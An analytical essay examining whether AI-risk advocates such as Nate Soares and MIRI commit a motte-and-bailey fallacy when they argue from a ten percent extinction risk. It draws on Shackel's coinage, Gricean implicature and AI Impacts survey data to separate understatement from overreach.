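# The motte-and-bailey accusation against arguing from a ten percent risk of AI catastrophe

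## What the accusation says and what it takes to prove it

Some people who campaign on the dangers of artificial intelligence believe that machines far smarter than humans would almost certainly kill everyone. Some of them also argue that a much smaller risk, such as ten percent, would be too high to accept. Critics call this a motte-and-bailey, after a type of medieval castle. The term means promoting a bold claim, defending only a modest one when challenged, and then returning to the bold one. People who use it usually mean to accuse someone of dishonesty as well as bad logic.

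KERA's December 2025 broadcast *When will A.I. want to kill us?* shows the pattern that critics object to. The guest, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI, and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The host, Krys Boyd, pointed out the word "would", rather than "could" or "might", in the book's subtitle about superhuman AI killing us all. Soares stood by the word. Boyd then remarked that many authors would be irritated to hear readers call their book alarmist. Soares replied that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, sees at least a ten percent chance that AI kills us all, that company heads talk of 25 percent, and that nobody would board a plane with a ten percent chance of crashing. He added that he thinks the odds are worse than that.

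Boyd's challenge was mild. Even so, a critic will think Soares weakened his claim from "would" to one in ten as soon as Boyd pushed back, while a sympathetic listener will take him to mean that the danger is unacceptable even by the optimists' estimates.

### The terms of the dispute

Soares told Boyd that superintelligence means AI that is better than the best human at every mental task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of MIRI's position, defines it similarly and adds that it includes economic, scientific and military abilities. The bold claim is about what happens if someone builds such a system. When the host of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) asked Soares the title question, he answered that building it soon, with anything like modern methods, "would be a death sentence".

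People in the field informally use p(doom) to mean a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Hinton, whose own range is 10 to 20 percent, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

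The ten percent argument is that even a ten percent chance of AI catastrophe is too high to accept, so governments should stop or restrict development. The argument doesn't depend on the figure being exactly ten. Campaigners like the number because many people outside their movement have given it. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers put at least a ten percent chance on human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The figure reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over ten percent. The argument usually relies on the comparison made in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), that almost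 nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

### Shackel's castle and its critics

Nicholas Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, coined the term "motte and bailey" to attack postmodernist philosophers. A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound (the motte), surrounded by land behind a ditch (the bailey). People wanted to live on the land. The tower was dark and dank, and served only to make the land easier to keep. Defenders could hold the ditch against a few raiders. When many came, they withdrew to the tower until the raiders gave up, then came back out. In Shackel's analogy, the bailey is a claim that its proponents want but can barely defend, and the motte is an easily defended claim that they do not much want.

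One of Shackel's examples is Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth is already power, and also that readers should understand "truth" as a system of ordered procedures for producing statements. The remark about power is startling if "truth" has its ordinary meaning. Shackel substitutes Foucault's definition wherever "truth" appears in the passage, and is left with some dull observations about institutions. He complains that Foucault's defenders enjoy the startling reading, answer critics with the dull one, and return to the startling one when the criticism stops.

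When the accusation is applied to AI, the bailey is the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the motte is the claim that there is at least a ten percent chance of it. This only partly matches Shackel's account, in which the motte is a claim nobody wants for its own sake and, in the simplest cases, a trivial truth. The ten percent claim is not trivial, and it is not especially easy to defend either, since Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers AI catastrophe a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. An advocate who thinks that ten percent is enough to justify a halt also has good reason to want the modest claim for its own sake.

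The two AI claims do not conflict either. Anyone who believes the probability is at least 90 percent must also believe it is at least ten percent, though not the other way round. A high-estimate advocate is someone who campaigns on AI risk and thinks catastrophe is very likely, roughly 80 percent or more, if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Such an advocate can assert both claims without contradiction. Any fault must lie in how the advocate uses them.

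In a later post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, written after others had taken up the idea, Shackel insists that a motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, meaning a body of propositions, and so cannot itself be a fallacy, which is an invalid argument. Someone commits the fallacy by exploiting the doctrine, most crudely by arguing "Motte, therefore Bailey". In the AI case, that would mean arguing from "at least ten percent" to "everyone dies". The distinction affects who can be accused. Although a critic cannot piece together a single argument from different things that different people said, Shackel holds that a critic of a doctrine can fault anyone who declares adherence to it, including true believers who advance the bailey while others defend the motte for them.

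Alexander did much to popularize the term. In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), he describes how someone makes a bold statement, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, insisting that this was the meaning all along, and returns to the bold one once the argument is over. One of his examples is an early version of the present dispute. He wrote that some believers in a technological "singularity" predict it with certainty, arguing that the word only means a time of unimaginably different technology, but everywhere else use it for a very specific scenario of an intelligence explosion.

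Alexander also credits a friend (he thinks it was Robby Bensinger, later first author on *The Problem*) with noticing the opposite move, which Alexander calls weak-manning. A critic attacks the weakest position that anyone on the other side really holds as though the whole side held it. Two people who know both terms can accuse each other indefinitely, so Alexander suggests dropping the labels and stating the proposition in dispute.

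Shackel overstates the case when he calls the diagnosis "invariably fatal". How defensible a claim is depends partly on who is defending it. A newcomer to AI risk may fall back on ten percent because that is all they know how to argue for, whereas Soares has a book's worth of arguments for the bold claim, whatever their merit. Most worked-out positions legitimately combine a firm core with more speculative claims. Someone who falls back to the core and stays there has conceded a point, and there is nothing wrong with returning to the speculative claims with better arguments. The remaining objection is to the habit of going back and forth, which Shackel calls "systematic vacillation". That happens in arguments between people, so nobody can detect it by inspecting a set of beliefs.

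### Five conditions

From all this it is possible to say what an accuser has to show:

1. The same speaker or organisation makes both claims.
2. The claims differ in substance.
3. The speaker presents them as one claim.
4. The speaker retreats to the modest claim under challenge.
5. The speaker then credits support won for the modest claim to the bold one.

Requiring a single speaker or organisation is deliberately stricter than Shackel's later post. His looser version suits a school whose members have signed up to a creed. Hubinger works for a company that builds frontier AI, and Soares wants an international halt to the race for superintelligence. Both say AI could kill everyone, but a critic would have to show that they hold one doctrine before treating Hubinger's ten percent as cover for Soares's "everyone dies". Without that, the critic is close to weak-manning. A shared doctrine is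 easier to show for an organisation. MIRI published *The Problem* as its own position, and in it Bensinger and colleagues call human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with current methods. They also quote Hinton's ten percent and his later remark that the risk is more than 50 percent.

Whether two claims differ in substance is harder to judge than it looks, because the numbers often answer different questions. Hubinger's figure is the overall chance of extinction within a decade. The bold claim is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, the two are related by

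P(extinction) = P(someone builds it) × P(extinction, given that someone builds it).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 12 percent chance that anyone builds superintelligence in the next ten years, and a 90 percent chance that it then kills everyone within that time. The overall risk is 0.12 × 0.9, or about 11 percent. That person could truthfully say "about ten percent" one day and "almost certain death if they build it" the next. The two statements are consistent, so a critic who quoted them side by side would not have found a retreat. Not everyone can use this defence. Bensinger and colleagues would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, so their estimate of the overall risk over that period must also be high unless governments step in.

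A critic could fairly press one passage in Soares (2026), *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, for presenting the two claims as one. Soares says he thinks the death of everyone on Earth is the most likely outcome, then describes "at least a 10% chance" of extinction as "a slightly weaker version of this view" that has gone mainstream among AI researchers. The word "weaker" marks the difference, but "slightly" makes it look small, when many of the researchers who would accept the 10% figure would reject the claim that extinction is the most likely outcome.

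Mentioning a lower number is not enough to count as a retreat. Bateman and Soares (2025), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, had a sharper exchange than the one on KERA. Jon Bateman, the host, said that much of the field accepts a serious risk of catastrophe, but only a minority thinks the problem is unsolvable for now and wants research to stop. He asked what the others were missing. Soares replied that many of them would welcome a stop, and argued from their own figures that nobody would keep a bridge open if it had a 25 percent chance of collapsing. That does not explain why the technical work will fail, which was what Bateman had asked. But Soares also said that he thinks those numbers are low, and promised to explain why before Bateman asked about something else. He briefly sidestepped the question but kept the bold claim. He would have retreated if he had dropped that claim or said that 25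 percent was all he had ever meant.

The argument misleads when support for a modest claim is counted as support for a bolder one, and an ambiguous pronoun can be enough to cause this. Later in the same conversation, Soares recalled a survey in which about 49 percent of the field gave more than a ten percent chance "that this just kills us all", and concluded that "it's not a fringe view". The survey supports him if "it" means the view that AI might well kill everyone, but not if "it" means the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, since a researcher who answers 15 percent thinks survival much more likely than not. Soares was replying to people who dismiss the whole worry as hype, so the first reading is the natural one. The accusation would be stronger against a campaigner who cited the same survey beneath the slogan "everyone dies".

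### Overreach and understatement

People in this debate use "motte-and-bailey" for two different complaints. The first is overreach, where the speaker uses the modest claim to protect the bold one from criticism, and so gets listeners to accept more than the argument supports. The second is understatement, where the speaker cites a low number to hide that their own estimate is high, so that listeners take them for a moderate.

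Overreach and understatement are nearly opposites, because overreach requires a bold claim that the audience has already heard and the speaker wants to shield, while understatement requires a bold belief that the audience has not heard. A speaker guilty of both would more or less have to address different audiences, for example by telling supporters that extinction is nearly certain and telling a legislator only that the risk is "at least ten percent".

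To prove overreach, a critic must show that all five conditions hold, which requires a sequence of dated statements. For example, an advocate might say in a speech that superintelligence will kill everyone, protest in a debate the following week that the point was only ever that ten percent is too much, and then send out a fundraising letter claiming that most AI researchers agree everyone will die. Together these statements would prove the charge, though each is weak evidence on its own. A single interview seldom contains the whole sequence, because the advocate usually returns to the bold claim later and with a different audience.

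Understatement is easier to prove, because it doesn't require a challenge or a retreat. The critic needs a record of the speaker's own estimate from around the same time, an occasion on which the speaker gave only the lower number, and some reason to think that listeners took that number to be the speaker's own. The usual defence is disclosure, which means stating one's own estimate alongside an argument that uses a lower one. Soares has a fairly good defence of this kind, because he told Boyd's audience that the odds were worse than the figures he had quoted. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) also reports that he publicly puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better than even. A strict critic might still find "worse than this" too vague, since it fits an estimate of 30 percent as well as one of 99 percent.

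Disclosing one's own estimate does not rebut a charge of overreach. A speaker can be open about putting the risk at 95 percent and still count every researcher who said ten percent as supporting that higher estimate. Carelessness often explains such overreach, but it is a less plausible explanation for understatement, because people generally know their own estimate when they choose to quote a lower one.

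## Identifying which kind of ten percent statement was made

Whether an advocate has understated their own estimate depends on their exact words. After a talk on AI risk, a listener may remember only that the speaker "said ten percent", which could describe four different statements.

| Kind | Sample sentence | What the speaker asserts | What a listener is likely to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own estimate | "I think it is ten percent." | The speaker's own probability is ten percent. | The speaker thinks we will probably be fine. |
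| Lower-bound statement | "It is at least ten percent." | The probability is ten percent or anything higher. | The speaker's own figure is ten percent or somewhat more. |
| Attributed estimate | "Researchers say ten percent." | Other people gave this figure. | The speaker finds the figure believable and may share it. |
| "Even if" argument | "Even if it were only ten percent, we should stop." | Ten percent would be enough to justify stopping. | The speaker's own figure is probably higher. |

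Lower-bound statements are common. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported Hubinger's remark as "more than 10%". In the same month, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at ten percent or higher, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* (2026). Neither remark alone shows whether the speaker's best guess is 11 percent or 60. Nanda also called the figure "ridiculously high", which suggests that he picked ten percent as a level that is already too high rather than as his best guess.

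People's own estimates can be hard to compare too. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) list Hubinger's figure, which covers the next decade, with two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 percent with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The three men were estimating different things, so these figures alone don't show who is most pessimistic.

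### How listeners hear more than the words

An implicature is what a listener reasonably infers from a remark beyond its literal content. H. P. Grice coined the word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* defines it as suggesting one thing by saying something else. Grice assumed that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and he set out several maxims that cooperative speakers follow, which a course handout, *Grice's System*, lists in full. The maxim of quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required." Under the maxim of quality, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for. Because listeners assume that a speaker is following both, they look for a reason when a remark is less informative than it could have been.

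The standard example is scalar implicature, to which Simons (2009), in *Implicature*, gives a detailed case study. Words such as "some" and "all" form a scale from weaker to stronger. If a teacher says that some of the students passed, parents will conclude that some failed, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had passed. Probabilities form a scale as well. Suppose a witness tells a legislative committee that the risk is at least ten percent. The members might reason like this:

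1. "At least ninety percent" would have told us more, and we obviously want to know.
2. A cooperative witness who believed that, and had grounds for it, would have said it.
3. So the witness either does not believe it or lacks the grounds.
4. The witness works on this subject and must have a view, so the witness probably thinks the risk is well below ninety percent.

The committee can reach step 3 from the maxims alone. Step 4 also requires the assumption that the witness has reached a view. The words "at least" weaken that assumption a little, because people often use them when they don't know the exact number. Someone who hears that at least ten people came to a party wouldn't conclude that exactly ten did, but would be surprised to learn that 95 did.

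### A speaker at 95 percent

Now suppose that the witness puts the risk at 95 percent, and that the committee has never heard of her.

If the witness says "I think it is ten percent", she has said something false, even though number words sometimes mean "at least". A mother of three can truthfully tell an official that she has two children, if two is what the form requires. A probability estimate can't be read this way, because the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it must add up to 100 percent. Anyone who gives ten percent to catastrophe gives 90 percent to avoiding it, and the witness believes the chance of avoiding it is five percent.

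"It is at least ten percent" is true, since 95 is more than ten, but it misleads the committee. The members will go through the steps above and settle on something like 10 or 20 percent, and nothing she said will correct them.

"Researchers say ten percent" is harder to classify. It is too loose to be true, because researchers disagree enormously. A careful version, such as "about half of the researchers who answered a survey gave ten percent or more", can be true, but it may still mislead depending on who says it. A reporter who quotes the survey implies nothing about her own view, but when a campaigner cites it as a reason to act, the committee may well assume that she roughly agrees with it.

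"Even if it were only ten percent, we should stop" is neither false nor misleading, provided that ten percent would be enough to justify stopping. The words "even" and "only" show that she is granting a low figure for the sake of argument. The committee does not learn that her own estimate is 95 percent, but nothing in the sentence suggests a lower one. Without those words, "If there is a ten percent chance, we should stop" no longer shows that she is granting the figure. "Since there is a ten percent chance, we should stop" asserts the probability, and most listeners would take it as her own estimate.

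Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel a conversational implicature without contradiction, and this gives a practical way to tell a false statement from a misleading one. "It is at least ten percent, and I would say 95" makes sense, but "I think it is ten percent, and I would say 95" is a contradiction.

Context alone can block the inference that "at least ten percent" is close to the speaker's best guess. If a committee member asks whether the risk exceeds the one percent threshold in some regulation, "yes, it is at least ten percent" answers the question and gives listeners little basis for inferring her best guess. The inference also fails if the chair has just introduced her as the author of a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She can even say openly that she would rather not give her own number but that nobody should go below ten percent. But context can make the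 inference much stronger. If the chair asks "What is your own estimate?" and she replies "at least ten percent", the committee will take that figure as close to her best guess, because that is what it asked for.

A cancellation that the original audience understands may not reach people who see only a quotation. According to Axios, the resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon that preceded Hubinger's remark drew over 110 million views, and millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. Most of them could not have known what any particular researcher had said before. A critic therefore has to establish what the actual audience knew, and a speaker who expects to be quoted in part should put the cancellation in the same sentence as the number.

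The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that implicature lets people mislead without lying. Whether that is any better than lying is a separate ethical question.

### Bensinger's objection to low numbers

People worried about AI have also complained about lower-bound statements. In 2021, Robby Bensinger commented on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI before 2070 at about 5 percent. He thought this was far too low, and he worried more generally that writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, had a habit of publishing low-sounding numbers about AI.

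One of Bensinger's examples was a 2016 forecast by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky gave a likelihood of "at least 10% with moderate robustness" that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, would arrive within 20 years. He did not estimate how likely the technology was to cause a catastrophe. Bensinger accepted that Karnofsky had sensible reasons to give only the bottom of the range, since it was easier to argue for and enough to justify the actions he was proposing. But Bensinger complained that readers never learned the actual estimate and came away anchored to the lowest reasonable number.

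Bensinger made a similar complaint about 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1 and 10 percent. He believed that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have put the risk of existential catastrophe alone above 10 percent. If he was right, most specialists' estimates fell outside the published range, and 80,000 Hours did not tell readers this.

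Bensinger treated the two examples alike, but they are different kinds of statement. Karnofsky gave a lower bound, which raises the problem of the witness at 95 percent, because he could have believed almost any higher figure and still have written something true. 80,000 Hours gave its own estimate with both a lower and an upper bound, so its wording doesn't raise that problem. If its staff believed what they wrote, they were at worst mistaken, though they should have told readers that many specialists disagreed.

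Carlsmith replied that Bensinger's picture of the specialists did not match his own evidence, and that people who choose to work on AI safety are more likely to be worried about it already. Another commenter offered Bensinger a bet, and the two agreed to look into a survey. One reader later summed up the safety researchers' view as about 30 percent. Carlsmith said that people deciding what to prepare for should pay attention to the higher estimates, and that he might revise the report to highlight them. But he thought anyone reporting a best guess should give it unadjusted, because people can inflate numbers to be on the safe side just as they can deflate them to avoid looking alarmist. He had tried to do neither, and a footnote to the report gave a range from 0.1 to 40 percent.

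Carlsmith's point also applies to the ten percent argument. If someone privately thinks the risk is 3 percent but tells a legislator, out of caution, that it is "at least ten percent," the statement is a false report of their belief, not just a misleading one. Bensinger's point is more awkward for advocates with high estimates, since it came from someone on their own side. If "at least 10%" left Karnofsky's readers with too low a number, it will leave an audience much further off when the speaker's real estimate is 95 percent. Neither man tested what readers remembered, so the size of the anchoring effect is a guess.

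### What AI Impacts asked researchers

The best-known attributed estimate is that half of AI researchers see at least a ten percent chance of human extinction. It goes back to the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by the research group AI Impacts, which contacted about 4,271 people who had published at either of two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses (17 percent), some of them partial. Journalists and commentators cited the results in *The New York Times*, *The Economist*, Vox and elsewhere.

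The actual figure behind "half" is 48 percent, from a question that mentions extinction only as an example. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that machines would some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked them to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the 559 people who answered, 48 percent gave the worst category at least ten percent, and 25 percent gave it zero.

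A separate, more direct question asked how likely AI was to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only 149 people answered, and their median was 5 percent, so fewer than half of them gave ten percent or more. Another 162 people answered a version that gave the cause of the same outcome as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10 percent. The higher median is odd, because a catastrophe with one particular cause cannot be more probable than a catastrophe with any cause. AI Impacts suggests that the difference could be noise between two random groups, or the common tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. Either way, the popular claim fits the control question fairly well but fits the general extinction question badly.

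Critics made a mistake of their own with these numbers. Some noticed that 149 is only about a fifth of the 738 respondents, or 3.5 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted, and concluded that nearly everyone had skipped the question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Katja Grace, who led the surveys, explains that the survey deliberately sends most questions to a random fraction of respondents. In 2023, on average, 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. A small random group does make the result less precise. For a share near one half, the 95 percent margin of error with 149 answers is about

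1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 149) ≈ 0.08,

or eight percentage points either way. That formula takes no account of the 83 percent who never replied to the 2022 survey, and they might have had different views. Grace's best evidence on this comes from the next round, in which respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5 percent median as everyone else.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of that much larger round. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers from six publication venues responded, a response rate of 15 percent. They received nearly identical questions, plus a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years.

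| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, assuming machines outdo humans at every task | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | under half |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | about half or more |
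| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Even the difference between "at least" and "more than" matters here, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so many probably wrote exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues mostly write "at least 10%" but once write "greater than 10%". "At least" must be right, because if 51% had answered above 10% on the control question, the median would also have been above 10%, and it was not.

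In the 2024 round, which Alexander cites, the share exceeded half. The popular claim is therefore closer to the truth now than when people began repeating it, as long as the speaker says "researchers who answered" and mentions disempowerment. Soares's 49 percent, in his conversation with Bateman, was less exact because he spoke only of AI killing everyone. The nearest published figures are 48 percent from 2022 and 47 percent from 2023, and neither question was limited to everyone dying. AI Impacts concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it was a small part.

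### Choosing which experts to quote

The same survey can supply several true but very different numbers. In 2023 the general extinction question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, because a minority of very high answers pulled up the mean. An advocate can therefore sound alarming by quoting the mean or moderate by quoting the median. Newspapers mostly chose the median. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) describes a run of headlines reporting that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity, which makes a wide disagreement sound like a shared opinion. Readers can also make the opposite mistake, and AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that a 5 percent median does not mean that only 5 percent of researchers expect disaster.

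The answer varies even more with the group surveyed. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study that asked about human extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a median of 0.38 percent, AI experts gave 3 percent, and specialists in existential risk gave 4.75 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who came to an event at Harvard, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent band. They had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so their answers are a poor guide to what other people think.

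The answers also depend on the form of the question. In one experiment that AI Impacts describes, respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Grace knows of only one such result and doubts that it undermines the surveys, but it is a reason not to treat ten percent as a measurement. Other surveys don't ask for probabilities at all. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a team at University College London asked over 4,000 researchers "What worries you most about AI?" and concluded that existential risk was not the greatest worry for most of them. That survey had a response rate of 4 percent, according to AI Impacts. Its results don't contradict the AI Impacts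 figures, since someone can give extinction a ten percent chance and still worry more about misinformation.

Campaigners can quote a survey accurately. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a global halt, cites the 2023 survey's finding that 38 percent of respondents gave at least a ten percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. This is the lowest of the four shares from that year. The paper keeps the survey's example of extinction and its condition that AI can outperform humans at every task, and it attributes the figure to respondents rather than to the whole field.

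An advocate might now also cite language models for the ten percent figure. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk put the general AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was exactly 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for human researchers. However, 18 percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what humans have published. An advocate who cited the models alongside the researchers would probably be counting some of the same opinions twice.

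Advocates who only want to show that researchers support a slowdown may not need a probability. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This is direct evidence of support for the policy, but it shouldn't be read as an estimate of extinction risk, since a researcher might want a slowdown because of job losses or misinformation.

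## Finding out what the speaker's own estimate is

A critic who accuses someone of understatement has to know what that person really thinks. This can be hard to establish even when the person has answered many times, because they can honestly give two very different numbers.

### One person, two numbers

Suppose an advocate thinks there is a 60 percent chance that someone will build superintelligence, and a 95 percent chance that it would kill everyone if they did. Leaving aside other routes to extinction, her overall estimate is 0.95 × 0.60, or 57 percent. Both figures are her own estimates, and she would naturally give the 95 percent when arguing that nobody should build superintelligence and the 57 percent when asked how likely we are to die. The overall estimate also depends on her view of politics. If governments agreed to a halt and she expected it to last, her overall estimate would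 fall steeply, but her estimate of the danger if someone did build superintelligence would still be 95 percent.

If a speaker estimates both the overall risk of catastrophe and the risk if superintelligence is built, a critic can check the two by dividing the first by the second, provided both cover the same period. The result is the speaker's implied probability that anyone builds superintelligence. For someone who says 95 percent if built but ten percent overall, it is about 10.5 percent, which would be surprising from a campaigner who also warns that companies are close to succeeding.

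Speakers also give different numbers for different outcomes. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* summarises the views of an anonymous associate professor of computer science who works on the alignment team of a major AI lab, trying to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. This researcher gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and an 85 percent chance that it would cause permanent human disempowerment. If extinction counts as one kind of disempowerment, that leaves 60 percent for futures in which people are alive but no longer in charge. Either number could be reported as the researcher's p(doom), since some people use the term only for extinction. A critic who found the two numbers in separate interviews could wrongly accuse the researcher of understatement.

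The same gap can appear without any numbers. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless alignment became more robust before anyone built it. He added, as Axios reported, that most people "could die" if that happened. He expects the loss of control but only calls the deaths possible, so a headline that presented both as expected would greatly overstate his view.

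People may also adjust their own number because others disagree. The author of *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s Why*, a 2026 forum post, assigned probabilities to eleven claims, at least one of which has to be true if AI is not going to doom us. This gave a 42.22 percent chance of doom. But the median superforecaster put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 at only 0.88 percent. The author gave the superforecasters a weight of 60 percent:

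0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 ≈ 17.42.

A year earlier, the same author's two numbers were 37.5 and 3.38 percent. The first barely changed, while the second grew fivefold, mostly because the author changed the adjustment method. The author admits that the 60 percent weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80 percent would have given about 9 percent, so the choice of weight determines whether the adjusted estimate falls above or below ten percent.

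A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described a similar adjustment that starts from other people's high estimates. The commenter found the arguments of worried specialists persuasive, deferred to them "at a discount", marked the result down again for possible bias in their community, and ended near 5 percent. Another commenter suspected that people who say 5 percent often just mean that they can't rule out catastrophe.

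An advocate with a high estimate will rarely get down to ten percent by allowing for disagreement. Someone who reaches 95 percent by their own reasoning would have to give the superforecasters' estimate a weight of about 90 percent, and people who defer that much to sceptics don't usually campaign for a worldwide halt. If such an advocate says "I think it is ten percent", it is more likely that they expect a halt and are giving an overall estimate that takes it into account, or that the statement is false.

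An interviewer can avoid most of this confusion by asking, "Taking into account the people who disagree with you, how likely is it that AI will have killed everyone by 2050?" This wording specifies the outcome, the period and how to treat disagreement, and it rules out an unstated condition such as "if someone builds it".

### What high-estimate advocates have said in public

The best-known advocates with high estimates have been publishing for years that they think AI catastrophe is nearly certain. They aren't doing what the charge of understatement often assumes, which is citing ten percent in public while telling friends that catastrophe is nearly certain.

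In March 2023, an open letter called on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign it. He wrote in TIME that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it." He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with governments willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI in anything like current circumstances was that literally everyone on Earth would die, and that he did not mean this as "maybe possibly some remote chance."

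His refusal is better evidence of what he believes than most interviews. Signing the letter would have given him a modest position and respectable company, which is what someone looking for a motte would want, and he turned it down in front of a mass audience. In a note added two days later, he said he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal and wrote, "I expect that we all die."

Yudkowsky gave no percentage in the article. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of it, under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, several commenters took his estimate to be 99 percent or more if business continued as usual. They may well have been right, but they inferred the number. A critic who quotes it as Yudkowsky's own misattributes it, as campaigners do when they turn a survey answer into something respondents never said.

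His view has not visibly softened since. The book he wrote with Soares keeps the condition, which DT Next's 2025 profile *DoomsdAI* quotes as "using anything remotely like current techniques". In January 2026 he debated three other writers on the future of intelligence, and Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) reports that he still believes that if anyone builds a black-box superintelligence, everyone dies.

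MIRI chose to state its views bluntly. In MIRI's 2024 communications strategy, its communications manager described being advised to sound more diplomatic, stay within the range of ideas that people in politics already find acceptable, and save up credibility. MIRI rejected this advice. "We are simply telling the truth as we know it," she wrote. The strategy's aim is to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and MIRI believed that policymakers would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone, including their own children. It accepted that some people might discount its views or stop inviting it to things.

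The strategy contains one smaller request. Until governments are ready to shut development down, MIRI asks them and the labs to build an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls that would make a later shutdown possible. MIRI doesn't lower its estimate of the risk when it makes this request.

MIRI's strategy contains no percentage either. The first commenter, whose own figure was below 20 percent, estimated that several people at MIRI put the chance of doom this century above 80 percent unless there is a global pause. MIRI has promised to be blunt, so a representative who gave an audience only a ten percent figure would be breaking its policy. This makes MIRI easier to hold to account than a group that never made that promise.

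Soares has given several estimates, which look inconsistent until they are sorted by condition. According to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), he told The Times that the probability of extinction was "at least 95%" if current trends continued. Although this is a lower bound, it leaves little doubt about his estimate, which can be at most five points higher. The journalist also wrote that Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three AI companies shared his view, because they had all signed a sentence about making the risk of extinction from AI a priority. Soares is not quoted as saying this, and Hinton's range is 10 to 20 percent. The journalist treated support for a modest claim as support for a bold one, and a critic who saw only the result might blame Soares.

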